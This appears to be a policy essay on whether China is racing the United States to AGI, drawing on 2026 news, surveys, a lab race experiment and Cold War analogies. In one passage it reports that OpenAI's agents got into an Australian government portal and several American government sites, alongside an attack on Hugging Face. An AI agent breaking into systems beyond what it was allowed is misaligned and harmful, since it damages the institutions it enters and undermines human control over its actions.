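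On 16 November *Qiushi* itself warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is as ambiguous as the one for AGI, since some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

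Even so, the article is important evidence about belief. The American case for racing relies on an intelligence explosion, and the party's main theory journal has now published a warning that one could happen. That doesn't show that the party accepts the rest of the case. The warning describes a danger to everyone, and it would take a further argument to conclude that the first country to get there would benefit.

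This shift was also less sudden than it looks. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) had carried an interview headed "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a *People's Daily* commentator discussed the dangers of superintelligence.

### Reading intentions from public texts

None of these documents would reveal a secret programme. Roosevelt did not mention the Manhattan Project in his speeches, and most members of Congress who voted to fund it didn't know what the money was for. Chinese censors could keep AGI out of the newspapers to protect a similar secret. Public texts are also written for particular audiences. The Chinese government uses five-year plans to tell provincial officials what to fund, and a chief executive who talks about AGI may want investors.

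China's plans are still useful evidence, because Chinese officials treat them as instructions. If Beijing wanted every ministry to help with AGI, it would eventually have to tell them. A national project would also be harder to hide than a small one, and outsiders could probably detect the scale of its chip and electricity use. The evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' cautious view that China doesn't appear to be racing yet. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He is right if the second race is for advantage in AI generally. As of November 2026, a Chinese state race to AGI in particular looks unlikely, though less unlikely than it did a year earlier.

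### How a false belief could come true

American belief that China is racing to AGI could start a race even if neither side lies or wants one. Suppose Beijing wants only better factories, but Washington believes it wants AGI. Washington cuts off China's supply of chips, helps American laboratories and announces that the winner will dominate. Chinese officials can't see inside those laboratories, but they can see the restrictions and hear the speeches, and a cautious official has to plan for the possibility that the Americans mean it. If China then starts an AGI programme as insurance, Washington's belief becomes true, and American spies will sooner or later find the programme.

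Each link in this chain would leave traces:

| Link | What it would look like | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington acts on its belief | Officials talk of winning and restrict China's access to AI | Plenty, though officials have other reasons too |
| Beijing sees American AI as a threat | Security officials name American models and companies | Yes, mainly over cyberattacks, spying and propaganda |
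| Beijing decides that coming second in AGI would be intolerable | Authoritative texts describe a lead in AGI as permanent or decisive | Nothing clear in public |
| Beijing changes what it does | The state pools chips, imposes secrecy and puts AGI ahead of applications | No sign of it |
| Washington takes this as proof | Officials cite a specific Chinese programme | Officials already make the claim, without a programme to cite |

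The first link is easy to document. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's call for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". The United States again tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China in November, the same week that Xi hosted the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين تدعو لتعزيز التعاون الدولي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

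Most of the evidence for the second link comes from a 13 September article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats and wanted China to compete militarily with countries such as the United States. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, Chen also expects countries ahead in AI to monopolise standards and to use national security to justify technology controls.

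Chen's fears are mostly about existing AI. He worries about hackers, foreign spies and faked videos that could set off political unrest. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's nightmare as people using AI to tear society apart before a rogue machine could. A minister with these fears will want better cyber defences, stricter censorship and Chinese chips, but not necessarily AGI. The security dilemma is clearly operating between the two countries, but so far it seems to have produced a contest over chips and cyber weapons rather than AGI.

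Yang argues in his essay that the export controls, together with huge demand at home, can free China from the Western habit of adding ever more chips and electricity. If Chinese engineers follow his advice, the controls will have made China less inclined to copy the American route to AGI.

American rhetoric may do its damage earlier, by weakening people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for those in China who were trying to advocate safety guardrails. This is a single remark at a meeting, but it is direct testimony about how the plan's wording was received in China, which is rare in this debate.

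If China does start to race, American belief won't necessarily be the cause. Chinese leaders could also change their minds because of startling results from their own laboratories or from American systems. The *Qiushi* website's commentary on loss of control followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Chen's article named two American models. In both cases the writers were reacting to what American AI had done, and toning down the speeches in Washington would not have prevented their reaction.

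### The bomb that Germany wasn't building

The Manhattan Project began from a reasonable but mistaken belief about a rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Germany did have a uranium project, but the historian Mark Walker shows in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that by early 1942 the German army had decided such weapons would come too late to affect the war. German research stayed at laboratory scale, while the Americans expanded theirs to industrial scale that same year.

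In late 1944, an American mission searching laboratories in liberated Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The work at Los Alamos continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because he thought only the threat of a German bomb had justified the work. He later recalled that colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

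A programme that starts from fear of a rival can easily continue after the fear has gone. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had factories, people whose careers depended on it, and a new target in Japan. Germany never learned enough about the project to respond to it, so the case doesn't show that one country's fear makes its rival race.

The Soviet Union did respond to the American bomb project. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes how the young physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed early in 1942 that articles on fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin. A small Soviet project followed, helped greatly by spies, and Stalin made it a crash programme after Hiroshima. The Americans had set out to beat Germany and ended up in a race with a country few of them had considered in 1939.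 Stalin would probably have wanted the bomb anyway once he knew it was possible, but he learned that from the American project.

The comparison with AI is flawed in several ways. Only the government was buying the bomb, whereas AI companies would keep building for profit even if nobody feared China. A nuclear test also proved that the bomb worked. No test of AGI would be as convincing, so a government could keep racing after it had won, or stop too early. And China doesn't have to guess what American laboratories can do from missing journal articles, as Flyorov did, since it can study many of their products. That could change if American companies kept their best models for internal use, because China would then have to interpret the lack of releases.

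### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a closer parallel to a mistake about numbers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960, and Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) connects its appeal to a wider argument about defence spending and the jobs that came with it. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

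The photographs didn't stop the American build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States was now well ahead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference. His successors built so many long-range missiles that the American belief of 1957 came true about a decade late. When the two countries froze their numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,618 launchers and the United States had 1,054.

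It is hard to say how much the belief contributed. The humiliation in Cuba and the Soviet arms industry's desire for orders would have pushed missile numbers up anyway. Khrushchev had also encouraged the original mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, whereas Beijing plays AGI down.

The more important difference is that the Soviet Union always wanted long-range missiles, and the Americans were wrong only about how many it had. With China, the dispute is about whether the government wants AGI. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images can't show whether it is training an AGI or serving chatbots. The missile gap also gives reason to doubt that better intelligence about China would end an American race, because by the time Americans learned the true Soviet count, groups in the United States had a stake in building the missiles.

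### Signs of a Chinese state race

More data centres, larger AI budgets and more talk of self-improvement would fit a policy of diffusion just as well as a race to AGI. These observations would fit only a race, or nearly so:

1. The state takes advanced chips from several companies and gives them to one laboratory or a merged national project.
2. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, and the government restricts their researchers' travel and publications. China has promoted open models because they win users and goodwill abroad, so it would be giving up something it values.
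3. A national plan sets AGI as a target in terms that can't mean general-purpose software, with a date, a budget and a senior official in charge.
4. Party journals begin to argue that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead, and that China must therefore be first.
5. Officials accept missed AI+ targets, and shortages of computing power in factories and hospitals, so that one training programme can continue.

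Either of the first two alone could have an innocent explanation. Beijing might merge laboratories to save money, or close its models because it feared that terrorists would misuse them. The fourth could be propaganda. Two or three of them within a few months would be strong evidence.

The best test may come when China has more chips, whether it makes them or buys them. At present, a government that doesn't want to race and one that lacks the chips to race would both spread AI through the economy and praise efficiency. With plenty of chips, the two would behave differently. If Beijing gave most of the new supply to manufacturers, cloud services and local governments, that would show its stated plans were sincere. If it gave most of it to one or two laboratories working on self-improving AI, Helberg's claim that China is racing to AGI would become true, whatever the cause.

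## Do warnings of catastrophe restrain the race or speed it up?

Officials who hear that AGI is close usually also hear that it may be catastrophic. If fear of catastrophe weakens their desire to race, stronger warnings should lead to slower development, binding rules at home and agreements with the rival country. But officials also learn from these warnings how powerful the technology would be. If that strengthens their desire to race, stronger warnings should lead to larger national programmes.

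Warnings might also change nothing. In the two-state example, a warning that raises the prize and the harm in the same proportion does not change a government's best choice. This possibility makes it harder to confirm that warnings speed up the race. A president who dismisses the warnings and races anyway is poor evidence, since he would have raced without them. Better evidence would be someone who took a warning seriously and therefore wanted his country to go faster.

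The first big wave of warnings, in 2023, fits both accounts. Roussel and colleagues describe an open letter that called for a six-month pause and warned that competing labs were cutting corners on safety. A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction followed two months later. About 60% of people in one poll supported the pause. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues think such events show that loss of control is coming to seem more damaging, which in their model makes a moratorium more stable. But neither the declaration nor the institutes limit how fast anyone builds AI. Over the same period, the Biden administration kept its chip controls, and in 2024 the USCC asked for a Manhattan Project.

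### Stories about AI

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the stories told in three texts: a warning of extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance. They argue that all three kinds of story treat the path of the technology as largely fixed and so narrow the choices that seem realistic. People who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics come to see reform as futile.

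A belief that superintelligence is inevitable would certainly encourage people to see AI development as a race, because the only remaining question would be who gets it. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, MIRI also concedes that a government or lab in control of superintelligence would briefly gain immense strategic power before the system took over. An official who trusts his country's engineers may remember the strategic advantage but forget the predicted loss of control.

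Still, MIRI asks for an international halt, so it can't think the outcome is entirely fixed. And three texts can't show what readers did after reading them. Governments also seem to have concluded that AI was inevitable largely on their own, before the warnings of 2023. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

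Talk of an AI race can also sustain itself without anyone fearing extinction. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which claims about a race justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Liu and Widder compared how officials and the public in the US and China talked about DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on Nvidia chips with specifications reduced to comply with American export controls. American officials took R1's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took the use of these chips as proof that the blockade had failed. Ordinary users were less interested in who was winning. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

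*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) suggests that once governments see AI as a race, everyone professes support for "responsible AI", but governments defer or dilute any rule that might slow them down. One of its examples is the G7's Hiroshima Process, which keeps reporting on the risks of advanced models voluntary so that no country hampers its own companies. If this is right, stronger warnings should produce more declarations and dialogues but few binding limits, a weaker restraint than the rival account predicts.

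### Surveys and experiments

No available study seems to isolate the effect of warnings about AGI on support for a race. A good experiment would show one group a text about extinction, a second group a text about a race with China, a third group both and a fourth group neither, then ask all four whether they support a crash programme, a slowdown and a treaty.

The closest evidence comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that all participants read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group also read an official's case for investing heavily to stay ahead. Another read a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read a similar warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of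 all people. The Musk text caused a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The other two texts had little effect.

This is the best experimental support for the view that the frames are rivals, but the catastrophe was a war. A warning about superintelligence might make AI sound more worth having, which a warning about war doesn't. The Hawking text also mentioned the risk of war and had little effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered. Most respondents didn't see racing and cooperating as opposites. Answers on military investment and on cooperation with China had a correlation of only −0.05.

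People can also add a new fear to their old ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people were shown news headlines. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, makes the point more generally. If this is also true of fear of China, someone who starts to fear superintelligence won't necessarily fear China any less, though Hoes and Gilardi didn't test that.

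The most direct sign of reinforcement comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries. The paper predicted that people who saw AI as risky would oppose its military use, but those people supported it more. One explanation it offers is that "risky" partly means "important" to some respondents. The reinforcing account supposes that officials think the same way, though a correlation can't show that fear caused the support.

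A different survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation when choosing between kinds of regulation. The two findings are compatible, because someone can want both strict rules for companies and better AI for the army, and a state AGI project would offer both. People who want strict rules also may not want to share them with other countries. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

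Warnings of extinction may not move the public much in either direction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most mobilising themes. If American politicians do restrain AI, they may be responding more to parents and workers than to people who fear superintelligence.

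Poll results on AI competition with China depend heavily on whether the question mentions a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country leading in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought American leadership was not too important or not at all important. Neither question mentioned a downside to leading. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China as a result. A year earlier, most voters in a poll by the same firm had also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down.

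RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China and has little to do with AI. This is weak evidence against the reinforcing account, because knowing about chatbots is very different from fearing superintelligence.

None of these surveys studied officials, who make most of the decisions. A laboratory game gives some idea of how people behave when they are in a race themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 players competing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who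 won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They responded more to each other than to the level of risk. When the two players were level, an unsafe choice by one nearly doubled the odds that the other would choose unsafely in the next round. Players tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead and more when they had fallen behind.

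These patterns come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas extinction would affect both sides. But if governments behave at all like these players, telling them that the danger is 90% instead of 60% will influence them less than showing them that their rival is being careful.

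### From a postponed order to joint guardrails

In May 2026 the Trump administration postponed an executive order on AI safety, reportedly because of China. If so, concern about the race outweighed concern about safety in this case. The delay held back a safety measure but didn't start a larger national programme, so it doesn't show that warnings speed up the race. Disagreements inside the administration or pressure from companies could also have delayed the order.

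The July attack on Hugging Face then gave people who warned of loss of control a real example. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, and similar reports about other laboratories followed. These incidents and the letter "Pacing the Frontier" made slowing down a mainstream proposal, as the rival account predicts. But the incidents may have persuaded people who had never listened to a warning. People can also want to stop rogue agents for cybersecurity reasons without expecting AGI.

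On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an industry-wide slowdown, third-party audits and coordinated international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. In passages of the essay quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", to give democracies "breathing room" to pace AI development effectively.

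Amodei's argument fits both predictions. He takes the danger seriously enough to ask his own industry to slow down, and he also treats it as a reason to hold China back. His argument only partly supports the reinforcing account, because he wanted export controls long before he called for pacing, and holding a rival back is different from speeding up at home. Anthropic has an interest in chip controls, and it might also gain from a slowdown that applied to everyone, which would help companies already near the front keep their position.

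Trump rejected the call the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by Monday he had pushed back against such calls three times in three days. TechSpot reports that he called the safety concerns a hoax.

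This looks like a defeat for restraint, but it is weak evidence that warnings feed the race, because Trump didn't believe them. The only sign that they did is his suggestion that winning would help address the risks, which is close to AGI realism. He may just have been protecting the economy. In November he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that the supposed threat from China serves mainly to justify an unpopular building boom, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

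Trump did take up one of the risk community's words. Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September that AI should be called "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Bostrom's book presented superintelligence as something to fear, but Trump meant the word as praise. This fits the reinforcing account, in which people adopt the idea that AI will be powerful and drop the warning that it is dangerous, though his choice of word didn't visibly change what his government did.

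A week later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, Trump called it an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so it is the diluted kind of restraint that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes. The summer's warnings and incidents probably contributed to it. The companies also had an ordinary reason to sign, because a voluntary accord can make binding laws seem less necessary.

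The Super Intelligence Force could turn out to support either account. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. Trump had already promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. If Clayton mainly does that, the Force is a modest step towards restraint. If it acquires a large budget and directs the companies' research, it will look much more like the national programme that Aschenbrenner predicted. The choice of an intelligence chief shows only that the White House sees AI as a matter of national security, a view that both frames encourage.

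When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is meant for urgent communication about AI incidents, and Veja reports that the details were still unsettled in November. Like the Cold War hotline, such a channel is useful to two countries that are racing and want to avoid an accidental war, so it is better evidence of restraint in a crisis than of restraint in development.

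Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after *Qiushi* warned about an intelligence explosion. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and talked about superintelligence without going into what the word meant. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

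This agreement is the strongest evidence of the year that the catastrophe and race frames work against each other, since leaders who had each heard the warnings agreed with their main competitor. But the guardrails, as described in public, don't limit how fast either country develops AI. They also extend an idea from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement requires a belief in AGI, because generals have good reasons to distrust even an autonomous weapon that is much less intelligent than a person.

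Domestic politics may explain some of the warmth. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more American farm products. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that both sides might want easy results to build trust. A general promise about human control is also fairly easy to make.

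The race continued during the summit. On the day of the meeting, a new American rule took effect that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through foreign data centres. American-based companies are exempt. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. A scandal at Nvidia is a likelier reason for the rule's timing than fear of superintelligence. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of the company over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that the scandal emboldened Congress's China hawks.

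Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). After announcing the guardrails, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent, a senior official, came closest to what the reinforcing account predicts, because he used a danger from AI as a reason to keep going. In an interview quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he called Chinese models dangerous and said that America's best defence was for its own labs to "continue at the frontier". But he was talking about cyberattacks, which a better model can help to defend against. The argument would be much weaker for loss of control, where the better model might be the problem. Bessent also said that the agreement with China had "nothing to do with competition", so he evidently saw no conflict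 between racing to build AI and promising to keep humans in charge of it.

### How large a lead is enough?

Trump and Amodei disagree about whether to slow down, but both treat America's lead over China as essential. Qian argues that this may rule out a slowdown for good, because no lead may ever feel large enough. Several people in Washington told her that America would be more comfortable pacing AI development if stricter controls on China put it further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from the policies themselves that the answer is "the larger, the better".

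Better measurements wouldn't necessarily help. Qian points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index has consistently shown Chinese models well behind, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or even winning. She thinks they confuse the ability of the best models with China's strengths in the inputs to AI and in how people use it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and no amount of electricity can replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

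Qian finds worries about China's advantages in talent and data similarly exaggerated. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's surveillance system and its unequal access to internet content are supposed to give it more training data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with each other. Whenever one worry turns out to be exaggerated, another can take its place. Qian calls the problem psychological and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

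Events in November support her. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says the evidence showed a widening American lead even before the scandal, but the government tightened its controls anyway. Trump himself said America was leading "by a lot". If a large lead made leaders feel safe enough to slow down, he should have been unusually willing to. In the laboratory game, players who were ahead tended to take fewer risks, but they had no voters, shareholders or export industry to satisfy.

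Qian is less convincing about the long run. Electricity and talent may hardly matter during a slowdown of a few months, but they could matter a great deal over five years, especially if China learns to make better chips. Uncertainty about the lead is also a practical problem as well as a source of anxiety, because Epoch AI's average of seven months and Graylin's two or three months would justify very different policies.

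The best reply to Qian is that Amodei treats the lead as a limit on how much democracies can slow down, so a lead of any size allows some pacing. Suppose America is seven months ahead and both countries have been progressing equally fast. If American companies cut their pace by a quarter and Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead will last 28 months. If the Americans halve their pace, it will last 14. Even a four-month lead, the bottom of Epoch's range, would allow 16 months at three-quarters speed. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

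Many safety measures would shorten the lead by far less than that. If Scott Alexander is right that they would slow development too little to decide the race, Washington could require testing and outside audits now and debate the lead only for proposals that would slow development significantly.

The reply shows that pacing is possible with a modest lead, but not that a government would choose it. Every month of pacing uses up some of the lead, so officials who already think China is too close behind would grow more worried and want to stop early. They could make this less likely by deciding in advance who will measure the lead, how much of it America is willing to use, and what would end the slowdown. An agreement with China would help more, since America could slow down without falling behind if China did the same. But China complained in the week of the summit about the chip controls that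 are meant to create room for pacing, and tightening them further could prevent the agreement that would let America slow down for longer.
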